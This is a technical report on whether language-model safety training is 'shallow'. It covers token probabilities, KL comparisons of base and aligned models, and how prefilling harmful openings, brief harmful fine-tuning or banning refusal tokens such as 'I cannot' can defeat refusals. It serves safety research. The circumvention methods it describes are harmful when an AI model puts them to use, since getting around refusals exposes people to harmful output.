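# Banning refusal words during text generation: what it shows about where a language model's safety behaviour lies

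## How a language model produces a refusal

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline certain requests, such as those for help in hurting someone. Refusals have often begun with stock phrases like "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". The software that runs a model can forbid those words, or it can write a different beginning and have the model continue from there. The model may then refuse in other words, change the subject, produce nonsense or do what the user asked. Researchers use these outcomes as evidence on whether safety training changes how a model handles harmful requests throughout, or mostly changes how its answers begin.

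### From a request to the next token

A language model takes in text and scores every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. OpenAI warns programmers that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word is split into tokens, so "time" with a space before it and "time" without one are different tokens.

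When a user sends a request, the software wraps it in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the answer begins, then splits the text into tokens. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a token's numbers based on the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are called activations, or internal states. The model uses the activations at the last position to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

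Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so they are not yet probabilities. A function called softmax converts them. If *z<sub>j</sub>* is the logit of token *j*, its probability is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens and suppose that, after a harmful request, the logits are 5 for "I", 2 for "Sure" and 1 for "That". The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, and the probabilities come out at 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Only the gaps between logits matter: adding ten to all three would leave the probabilities as they were. A gap of 3 makes one token about twenty times as likely as the other.

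The software still has to pick one token. Greedy choice takes the token with the highest logit, so the toy model always begins with "I". *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models cope on ordinary tasks when their preferred words are unavailable, describes greedy choice as following the model's most confident path. Random sampling instead draws a token according to the probabilities, so about one answer in twenty-one begins with "Sure". A setting called temperature, which divides all the logits before the softmax, changes how often this happens. At a temperature of 2, "Sure" begins 16.4% of the toy model's answers, up from 4.7%. A greedy test therefore records one fixed answer per request, while repeated sampling of the same request gives a refusal rate.

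The chosen token then joins the text, and the model runs again on the request plus everything in the answer so far. After "I", the token "cannot" may have a high probability; after "Sure", the likely continuation is a comma and the start of some instructions. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, each one conditional on the request and on all earlier tokens of the answer:

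$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The model cannot erase a token once it has been generated. It can write "Sure" and decline a sentence later, but the text before the refusal remains in the answer. The model also processes earlier tokens in the same way whether it generated them or someone typed them in. Every experiment that supplies the start of an answer relies on this.

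### Where the stock openings come from

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with another question, since both are common in its training text. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) put each request in a simple layout with user and assistant labels to get usable answers from base models. An aligned model follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Turning a base model into an aligned one takes further training, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual mixture of training methods.

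The first part is imitation. Developers collect requests with well-written answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust the model so as to reduce the quantity

$$-\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the written answer in turn. The second part is reinforcement learning: the model writes answers of its own, people or a model trained on people's judgements rate them, and training makes the kind of answer that scored well more probable. Some developers replace this with a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers.

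Both parts of safety training favour a standard opening. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that most answers in a public set of safety-training examples consist of a boilerplate refusal followed by the reasons for it. The refusal statement is easy to learn because it hardly changes from one request to the next, while the reasons vary. A base model also already tends to keep declining after the words "I cannot", because text that starts that way usually continues as a refusal. Raising the probability of a few opening tokens is therefore enough to produce most of the behaviour that raters reward. Qi and colleagues add that once a model reliably opens with a refusal, the answers it generates during reinforcement learning almost never begin harmfully, so the training has little chance to correct what would follow a harmful beginning. They call the result shallow alignment,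 meaning safety training that changes the output probabilities mainly at the first few tokens.

Models of that time opened most of their refusals with the same few words. Qi and colleagues found that, on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a version of Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Newer models' refusals are less formulaic. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified how they declined. Three of the older models usually refused without giving a reason. GPT-4o gave none in 92% of its refusals, the smaller Llama 3.1 in 77% and the larger in 68%. Across all 16 models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request would do. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models, the share of refusals containing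 an apology fell from more than 90% in models released in early 2024 to between 0 and 4% by early 2026. Refusals have remained direct, with 90% containing a phrase that plainly negates the requested action.

This drift makes refusals harder to measure. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase from a fixed list, a method taken from earlier work. This method misses refusals that open with their reasons. If the listed phrases were banned, it would count almost no refusals, whatever the model wrote instead. Having a person or a second model judge the whole answer avoids the problem but introduces the judge's own errors.

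Kim and Kim also tested whether a model needs the stock statement in order to refuse. They trained four small base models, each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the refusals. When the refusals gave only reasons, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark and 6% in another. When they also included the statement, it complied with 2% in both. The difference was larger on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a good photo. On one set of these, the model trained on reasons alone properly answered 71%, compared with 39% for the model trained on the statement and reasons.

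The exact wording of the refusal statement seems to matter less than whether it is always the same. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reasons-only refusal in the training data, the figure fell to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. With fifteen different wordings of the refusal statement, it was 55%. They also tried attaching the statement only to refusals of requests containing "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88%. When they attached it to refusals for other words instead, the figure stayed at 88 to 90%. These are small, lightly trained models, so the numbers may not carry over to commercial systems, but in these experiments the models came to associate a fixed opening with single words in the request.

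### Three ways to intervene

A *token ban* sets the logits of chosen tokens to minus infinity, or lowers them sharply, so that the model does not produce them. *Prefilling* writes the first tokens of the answer for the model and lets it continue. *Forced decoding* overrides the model's choice of token at one or more steps, at the start of the answer or later. EasyDeL's *logits process*, part of a software library's manual, describes forced decoding in terms of the formula above. The program sets the forced token's logit to 0 and all the others to minus infinity, so softmax gives the forced token a probability of 1.

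Banning tokens, prefilling and forced decoding all leave the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged. After a ban, the model's probabilities still determine which of the remaining tokens is chosen, while prefilling and forced decoding set the token directly.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs them can do all of this. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, a manual page for a widely used free library, explains how to get the score of every vocabulary token at each step and the activations of every layer. It also documents tools that alter the scores before a token is chosen.

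Users of a model that runs on the provider's computers have only the controls that the provider offers. On supported models, OpenAI lets programmers add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, says the lowest values should ban the token. OpenAI warns that the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens. Microsoft listed the bias and temperature settings as unsupported for the reasoning models it hosted in 2025, which work through a problem before answering.

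Prefilling is now less widely available. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended putting the desired first words in the assistant's message to enforce a format or skip a preamble. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onward reject such requests with an error, though earlier ones still accept them. That guide mentions that people had used prefills to get around unnecessary refusals, and says that Claude now refuses more appropriately. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms the restriction for the newest models and tells programmers to leave out the sampling settings as well. Outside researchers can therefore run the full range of experiments only on models with downloadable weights, and their findings may not hold for the strongest hosted systems.

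On hosted services, some refusals do not come from the model's tokens. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a safety filter blocked about 2% of the requests, and the user received an error instead of an answer. Claude Fable 5.2 also runs with separate safety classifiers, which are programs that can decline a request themselves. Researchers cannot learn anything about such filters by banning words in the model's output.

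### Words, positions and internal states

The question of whether a model's safety is superficial can mean three things. It can mean whether refusal depends on particular *words*, so that a model without its usual phrases can no longer decline. It can mean whether refusal depends on particular *positions*, so that a model that doesn't decline at the start of its answer never will. Or it can be about *internal states*, and whether some identifiable pattern in the activations causes the refusal, whichever words express it and wherever they appear.

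A model's refusal can depend on how its answer begins without depending on a particular phrase. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house, and the model replies "I cannot help with that." An experimenter bans that phrase, and the model instead writes that breaking into a home is a crime and suggests calling the neighbour, so the refusal did not depend on those words. The experimenter then lifts the ban and prefills the answer with a sentence that agrees to help, and the model goes on to give instructions. The start of the answer mattered here, because the model did not refuse later on. While the model is giving instructions, the experimenter examines its activations and finds that the pattern distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, called a harm representation, is as clear as before. The model still contained the information that the request was harmful, but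 that information no longer led to a refusal.

This model's safety would seem robust if tested only with the ban, but superficial if tested only with the prefill. The prefill result is also harder to interpret, because the prefill both removes the refusal from the first positions and adds agreeable words that every later token depends on.

Every refusal depends on the model's internal states, because the model computes its logits from its activations. The narrower claim worth testing is that one particular pattern in those activations determines whether the model refuses. To test it, an experimenter has to strengthen or remove the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Detecting the pattern is not enough, because a harm representation can be present without a refusal, as the example of the locked house shows.

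## How far into the answer safety training reaches

Researchers can study how the effect of safety training varies across an answer by comparing an aligned model with the base model it was trained from. The two share a vocabulary, so a researcher can give both the same request and the same partial answer, then compare the probabilities they assign to the next token. Repeating the comparison along the whole answer shows how much training changed the model's output at each point.

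### Comparing two models at each position

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the aligned model gives token *v* the probability *P(v)* and the base model gives it *Q(v)*, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. It grows when the aligned model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. The toy model from earlier gave "I" 93.6%, "Sure" 4.7% and "That" 1.7%. Suppose its base version gives them 10%, 60% and 30%. The term for "I" is 0.936 × ln 9.36, or about 2.09. The other two terms are slightly negative, which brings the total to 1.92. Swapping the models gives 2.17, so their order matters.

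Qi and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 for Llama-2-7B and Gemma 7B. They took the 330 harmful instructions of their benchmark and had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused write a harmful answer to each. At position *k*, both the aligned and the base model received the instruction *x* and the first *k* − 1 tokens of that harmful answer, and the researchers computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

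In both model families the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

The result depends on the text being a harmful answer. At the first position, the models' only input is the request, and the aligned model puts most of its probability on the opening of a refusal. By the twentieth position, both models are continuing nineteen tokens of harmful text, and they predict similar next tokens. A base model tends to continue such an answer, so the aligned model probably will too. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling the start of a harmful answer, and the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to more than half as they supplied more tokens.

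Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, use a simpler measurement for the first token alone. They take the highest logit among refusal tokens and subtract the highest logit among affirmative ones. In the toy model this gap is 5 − 2 = 3. Across three model families, alignment widened the gap, as expected, on 97.5 to 99.8% of harmful prompts. The gap doesn't measure the effect on later tokens, and it depends on which tokens the researcher counts as refusals. That choice is harder for newer models, which vary more in how they decline.

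### Refusal openings given to base models

If safety training mostly changes the opening, a base model given a refusal opening should behave much like an aligned model. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling five such openings and letting base models continue. The table gives the percentage of the 330 requests that got a harmful answer.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma 7B base |
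|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

Without a refusal opening, the aligned versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests, and with one they gave no harmful answers. The longest opening brought both base models close to these rates. "I apologize" alone worked less well, perhaps because an apology can lead to many things besides a refusal.

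A GPT-4 model rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and Qi and colleagues counted only those rated 5 as harmful, so an answer that gave partial help could pass as safe. The base models' refusals may also have been no more helpful than a sentence or two of boilerplate. The experiment does confirm that base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun.

Training could therefore have made Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse just by raising the probability of the few words that open nearly all of its refusals. The KL comparison suggests that this happened, although neither experiment tracked the model during its original training.

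A short calculation shows why the shortcut can satisfy a safety test. Let *h* be a harmful answer, *h*<sub>1</sub> its first token and *h*<sub>>1</sub> everything after that. The probability of the whole answer is

$$\pi(h \mid x)=\pi(h_1 \mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Qi and colleagues consider an extreme case in which training sets the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives this harmful answer when it writes freely. But if something else supplies the first token, the model is certain to write the rest. If the factors were instead 0.001 and 0.9, the model would give the answer about once in 1,100 attempts when writing freely, and nine times out of ten once the first token was there.

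A test that only counts refusals of ordinary requests measures how the model behaves in normal use, so this model gets the same good score as one that would stop partway through a harmful answer.

### Why training changes the opening most

The training examples are part of the explanation. People who write example refusals decline from the start, since it would be odd to write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Imitation training therefore includes almost no examples of what to do after a harmful beginning. Reinforcement learning adds few, because a model that already opens with refusals rarely writes a harmful beginning.

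Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns the argument about reinforcement learning into a theorem. The analysis starts from a common training objective, which lowers the expected harm of an answer while charging a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. Write *h<sub>t</sub>* for the harm one would expect from the finished answer after seeing its first *t* tokens. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust the weights θ, splits into one term per position:

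$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance measures whether the choice of token at position *t* is associated with more or less harm. If opening with "I" leads to an expected harm of 0.01 and opening with "Sure" leads to 0.9, the choice matters a great deal, and training pushes towards "I". After "I cannot help with that", the expected harm may be zero whichever word comes next, in which case the covariance is also zero and the position contributes nothing.

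Young defines the harm horizon as the point after which the harm is fully settled, and shows that every position beyond it gets a gradient of exactly zero. The penalty for leaving the base model still applies there, so changing those positions adds to the penalty and brings no benefit. On this account, more data or better optimisation would not deepen alignment unless the objective changed too.

The theorem assumes that the opening of an answer determines whether it is harmful. If a model sometimes says "Sure" and then refuses, its later tokens also affect the outcome and do receive a gradient, though a weak one if such answers are rare in training. The theorem therefore explains why a shallow model stays shallow better than it explains how the model became shallow. Young also notes that developers estimate harm with a reward model, a second model trained on people's preferences, whose scores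 may themselves depend mainly on the early tokens. *Shallow Preference Signals*, a study by a separate group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), provides some evidence for this. It found that the difference between better and worse answers in preference data often lies in the early tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a different explanation for training by imitation. When a model learns to imitate a written refusal, the push on the correct token's logit is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model currently gives that token. A base model that gives "I" a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98. If it then gives the last word of "I cannot help" a probability of 0.95, the push there is only 0.05. The model already predicts the rest of the refusal well, so training on the later tokens changes it little.

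Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions that each came with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the average probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They assume in their proof that later tokens are nearly certain, but the measured averages were closer to 0.5. At that value, every possible set of probabilities satisfies the bound in the proof. The measurements therefore support a weaker version of the argument, in which the model learns less from later tokens than from early ones but still learns something from them.

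Bach, Nguyen and colleagues give a third explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They argue that the cause is training on sequences, whatever the method. Early tokens depend on less preceding text, so their training signal is less diluted. They also influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive a signal from many parts of the answer, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction. If the opening fails to establish that the answer is a refusal, errors build up because the later positions have had too little training to correct them.

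The weak point of this account is the idea of weights "behind" the early tokens. As Young points out, these models use the same weights at every position, so training cannot strengthen one set for the opening and neglect another for the rest. If the account were right, all further training, including training on recipes or computer code, would also change openings the most.

Lyu and colleagues' explanation and Young's are compatible, since one concerns imitation and the other reinforcement learning, and developers use both. But they suggest different remedies. If later tokens teach little because they are easy to predict, harder examples, such as refusals that follow a harmful beginning, should make safety training reach further into the answer. Young's argument implies that the training objective needs a new term that rewards turning back. In practice the two remedies are similar, and Qi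 and colleagues had already tried training on such recovery examples in 2024.

None of these explanations is established for commercial models, whose training data and methods are mostly secret. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are similarly cautious about the related idea that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. They class it as a set of hypotheses tied to particular models and interventions.

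### What further training undoes first

If refusal depends on a few opening tokens, a little more training should be enough to remove it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and tracked the changes token by token. The model answered 1.5% of the benchmark's requests harmfully before this training, 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six.

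The aligned model and the new examples differed most at the opening tokens. The imitation loss, −ln *p*, is 6.9 for a compliant first word with a probability of 0.001 and 0.7 for a later word with a probability of 0.5. The gradients were correspondingly larger at the first few positions, where the model's probabilities had also moved furthest from their original values after a few steps.

Harmless training data had a weaker effect of the same kind. When Qi and colleagues trained the same model to write database queries, harmful answers rose to 13.6% after ten steps. With dialogue summaries, they rose to 22.1%. Hundreds of further steps raised these figures only to 14.9% and 25.5%. The researchers hypothesize that the model had learned to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the new examples went straight to the answer. Under this hypothesis, correcting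 the mismatch took large updates to the first few tokens, which may also have disturbed the refusal openings.

The speed of the collapse fits shallow alignment, but it doesn't prove that the opening tokens were responsible. Every update changes weights that the model uses at all positions, so something else that matters for refusal may have changed in the same six steps. Qi and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they held the opening probabilities in place while training continued.

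### The same comparison on newer models

Bach and colleagues repeated the KL comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model than Llama-2 and the first Gemma, and found the same pattern. The divergence was about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 towards the twentieth token. *A2D* (2025) found that the divergence was highest in the earliest steps of writing even in two versions of LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill in the words of an answer in any order.

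A late value of 0.5 is low but not zero, and an experiment by Bach and colleagues gives some idea of what the remaining difference does. At each step, they lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the difference. This exaggerates whatever alignment has changed. They then prefilled four tokens of a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went on to comply in 47.5% of cases without the adjustment and 0.2% with it. The procedure's only information about harm came from the difference between the two models, so that difference must still have favoured refusing. Without the adjustment, it was too small to prevent compliance in nearly half of the cases.

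The tokens that the base model favoured were mostly punctuation, line breaks and common words, and few were harmful in themselves. Bach and colleagues counted about 45 of them in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones at the first positions, and about 35 and 25 at later positions. They take this as a sign that safety training is unfinished. But because probabilities add up to one, any two models that differ must each give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. The researchers also name a base model from the Llama 3.1 release and an aligned model from the earlier Llama 3 release for these counts, which may explain some of the difference.

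Models that assess a request before answering can show a different pattern of divergence across the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the request and then produce a token that states its decision. It compared this model with an unaligned model that also assesses the request first, which removes most of the difference in format. The divergence between the two was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision token and then faded. Both models differed sharply from the base model from the first token onwards, because the base model starts answering immediately.

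This is expected if, as Young argues, training changes the positions where harm is decided. In older chat models, those happened to be the first few words. The peak moved because the decision moved. The model still has one stretch of text that matters most, and after the decision it again behaves much like its unaligned counterpart.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train reasoning models for safety, reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer. This is the clearest exception so far to the early peak. The same model stayed close to its starting point on general questions, so the training did not change everything it wrote. A KL curve cannot show whether the change makes the model safer at those later positions.

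### Reading high and low divergence

KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, not whether the difference is an improvement. Qi and colleagues tried to deepen alignment by training on recovery examples, which raised the divergence at later positions. But they call KL a "neutral measure" and rely on separate tests to show that the model had become safer.

Young gives a reason to expect misleading divergence values. A model uses the same weights at every position, so changing the opening of its answers will also shift its later probabilities somewhat. The model can then differ from its base version deep into a harmful answer without being any more likely to stop. Young proposes measuring both the divergence and the probability that the model begins to refuse after a harmful beginning, at each position. If only the divergence is high, the alignment is still shallow.

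Low divergence values can also mislead, because a small difference that persists over many tokens can matter more than the curve suggests. Suppose that, at each token of a harmful answer, a base model has a 0.01% chance of breaking off to refuse and its aligned version has a 1% chance, and that they are otherwise identical. The divergence at each position would be only about 0.04, barely visible on a chart that begins near 2. Over 100 tokens, the aligned model would break off 63% of the time and the base model 1% of the time.

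The early peak also appears in answers to ordinary requests. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had made a similar comparison before Qi and colleagues, using 1,000 mostly ordinary requests. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer them and checked how the base model ranked each token. The chosen token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models diverged less as the answers went on. In three pairs of models, only 5 to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were stylistic words, such as "Hello", "Thank" and "However", or refusal words, such as "cannot" and "sorry".

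Any chat training teaches a model how to begin an answer, and the base model can usually continue an answer once it has started. A comparison between a base model and a finished chat model therefore includes the effects of all chat training, not just safety training. Some of the early peak on harmful requests must come from learning to answer as an assistant, but the curve alone does not show how much.

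One result suggests that safety still has a different pattern from helpfulness. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes a method that corrects an unaligned model only at positions chosen by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. These positions were mostly near the start of the answer on harmful requests, but were spread more evenly on ordinary requests, where the aim was to make the answers more helpful. The method selects positions by the model's uncertainty and does not measure what training changed, so the result adds to the findings of Lin and colleagues without contradicting them.

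### Positions and words

A curve of divergence by token position averages over many answers and ignores which words appear in them. Nearly every refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat starts with the same words, so the effect of position is hard to separate from the effect of wording. A peak at the first token could mean that training changed how the model begins its answers, or that it changed the probability of a few particular words that happen to come first.

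Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, using Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model. They took the model's own answers to 500 harmful requests and measured how far the model diverged at each token from a copy of itself given an extra instruction to be safe. The divergence was highest in the first 10 tokens and faded after the 30th. They then took the ten tokens with the largest divergence and split each value into the amount typical of its position and the excess specific to that token.

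The excess was the larger part. It was high for words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and for formatting such as "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold text. So both the place and the word mattered, at least in this model.

Fu and colleagues also trained the model to imitate safe answers that it had written under a safety instruction. Afterwards, the model still differed from a copy given that instruction throughout the answer, including the opening. The probabilities of several compliant openers had come close to the copy's, but those of formatting marks and alternative spellings of the same openers had not. They attribute this to the imitation loss, which gives no extra weight to the few tokens that determine whether the answer is safe. This qualifies the argument of Lyu and colleagues, because early tokens may get the strongest push in training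 and still be only partly corrected.

The experiment measures the effect of an instruction, which may differ from the effect of safety training. The model mostly complied in the text that Fu and colleagues examined, so the words the experiment identifies also belong to compliant answers. The experiment does not show how much a refusal depends on "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and comparing probabilities cannot show what a model would write if those words were banned.

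## How a token ban works as a test

If a model still declines under a token ban, its refusal did not depend on the banned words. If it stops declining, the cause may be the missing words or some other effect of the ban, and most of the work in designing the test is distinguishing the two.

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the tokens in the banned set *B* drop out of the softmax sum:

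$$p'_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k\notin B}e^{z_k}}\ \text{ for } j\notin B,\qquad p'_j=0\ \text{ for } j\in B$$

The ban multiplies the probability of every remaining token by 1/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the total probability of the banned tokens before the ban. A token that was twice as likely as another therefore stays twice as likely.

### One model under five bans

Suppose a model has six possible openings after a harmful request, with logits of 6 for "I", 5 for "Sorry", 4 for "As", 3 for "Unfortunately", 2 for "Sure" and 1 for "Here". The first four usually begin a refusal ("As" leads to "As a language model"), while "Sure" and "Here" usually begin a helpful answer. The exponentials of the logits add up to 636.6, and the two helpful openings account for 10.1 of that, a combined probability of 1.6%. The table shows what happens as an experimenter bans the refusal openings one after another.

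| Banned openings | Greedy choice | Probability of "Sure" or "Here" | Injected surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "I" | 1.6% | 0 bits |
| "I" | "Sorry" | 4.3% | 1.44 bits |
| "I", "Sorry" | "As" | 11.9% | 2.89 bits |
| "I", "Sorry", "As" | "Unfortunately" | 33.5% | 4.33 bits |
| All four | "Sure" | 100% | 5.77 bits |

The result of a token ban can depend on how many refusal openings the experimenter bans, even when the model and its logits are the same. With greedy decoding, banning two openings produces an answer that begins with "As" and probably goes on to decline, so the model looks robust. Banning all four produces "Sure", which leads the experimenter to conclude that the model's safety was superficial.

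Random sampling makes the test harder to interpret. With "I" and "Sorry" banned as openings, about one answer in eight begins with an affirmative word, compared with one in 63 without the ban. The model's scores for "Sure" and "Here" did not change, and their probabilities rose only because the banned words' probability was redistributed among the remaining words.

The 100% in the last row comes from the tiny vocabulary. A real model has tens of thousands of other tokens, including the first words of sentences such as "Breaking into a home is a crime". The result of the test depends on whether tokens like these rank above "Sure" once the stock refusals are banned.

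### Choosing what to ban

In some models, a very short list of first tokens covers nearly all refusals. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked two models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, "I" was the first token of 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other answers. In Qwen3-8B, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other answers. These figures are partly circular, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot".

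*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) avoids this problem by having a language model and human reviewers rate whole answers with the same rubric. By these ratings, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave 3,516 refusals, and "I can't" accounted for about 88% of them. Banning the phrase would therefore have left about 400 refusals untouched. Even this one phrase corresponds to two token sequences, because the apostrophe can be either of two characters.

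A list also goes out of date: one drawn up in early 2024 would ban apologies, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models hardly use.

Long ban lists can also block ordinary words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play the Italian version of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. In one condition, the software banned every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word. On one card, the forbidden phrases included *per la miseria*, an exclamation. Because *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") are among the most common words in Italian and the beginnings of many others, the program masked 2,171 tokens, including basic prepositions and articles. A refusal ban built in the same way from "I", "can" and "not" would block much of ordinary English.

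Candussio and colleagues avoided some of this damage with a second method, which lets the model finish each word, checks it against the list, and goes back to rewrite the word only if it is forbidden. The experimenter also has to decide how long the ban lasts. A ban that covers only the first token still lets the model write "Well" and then "I cannot". If the ban covers the whole answer, the model can't use "I" in any later sentence, including those that aren't part of a refusal.

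Telling a model to avoid certain words is a different test from banning them, because the result depends on how well the model follows instructions. In the Taboo study, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model avoided the forbidden words in 34.0% of descriptions when the prompt did not mention them, 91.2% when the prompt listed them, and 98.5% under the ban. People who read the models' descriptions guessed the word being described 38.1% of the time under a ban and 23.4% under an instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a ban pushes the model towards precise paraphrases, while an instruction makes its descriptions overcautious and vague. The study had only eight human participants, but it suggests that a model can often express the same thing without its usual words.

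### Measuring how hard a ban pushes

The number of banned tokens is a poor measure of how much a ban disturbs a model. Kamijo and colleagues use injected surprisal instead, which is the last column of the table above. If the model's preferred token is *x*<sup>nom</sup> and the ban makes it produce *x*\*, then

$$\Delta S=\log_2 P(x^{\text{nom}})-\log_2 P(x^{*})$$

with both probabilities taken from the original distribution, before the ban. The denominators cancel, so under greedy choice the injected surprisal is the gap between the two logits divided by ln 2, or 0.693. Banning "I" moves the toy model down one logit, which is 1.44 bits. Banning all four refusal openings moves it down four logits, or 5.77 bits, because "Sure" was originally about 55 times less likely than "I".

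The measure shows how strongly a ban changes the model's output, but not whether the new output is still a refusal. In the three-token model from the start of this report, where "I" had a logit of 5 and "Sure" had 2, one ban measures 4.33 bits and produces "Sure", which begins a compliant answer. In the six-token model, three bans also measure 4.33 bits, but they produce "Unfortunately", which begins another refusal.

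### Decoding-Level Taboo

Kamijo and colleagues developed the measure for a stress test they call Decoding-Level Taboo. Whenever the model is about to start a new word, the software bans the tokens the model currently ranks highest, rather than tokens from a fixed list. The mildest setting bans only the top token, and harsher settings ban the top two, four or eight. The model has to find another way to continue each time, until the answer ends.

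The bans apply only at the start of words, since a ban in the middle of a word mostly ruins its spelling. Banning the top two tokens mid-word instead reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Gemma-3-12B scored 1% with mid-word bans and 81% with word-start bans, even though the word-start bans had higher injected surprisal.

The main experiments compared base and aligned versions of the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. For each model, Kamijo and colleagues took the problems it normally solved and counted how many it still solved under the ban. The table gives the results for mathematics.

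| Model | Base, top token banned | Aligned, top token banned | Aligned, top eight banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |

In three of the families, the aligned model kept much more of its accuracy than its base version, even though the ban disrupted it more, as measured in bits. Aligned models in these families tend to be more confident in their first choice, so removing that choice is a larger change. Alignment barely helped Llama-3.1-8B, but the aligned 70-billion-parameter version kept 75% of its accuracy under the mildest ban, compared with 36% for its base version. The 70-billion-parameter result comes from a single run on 100 problems.

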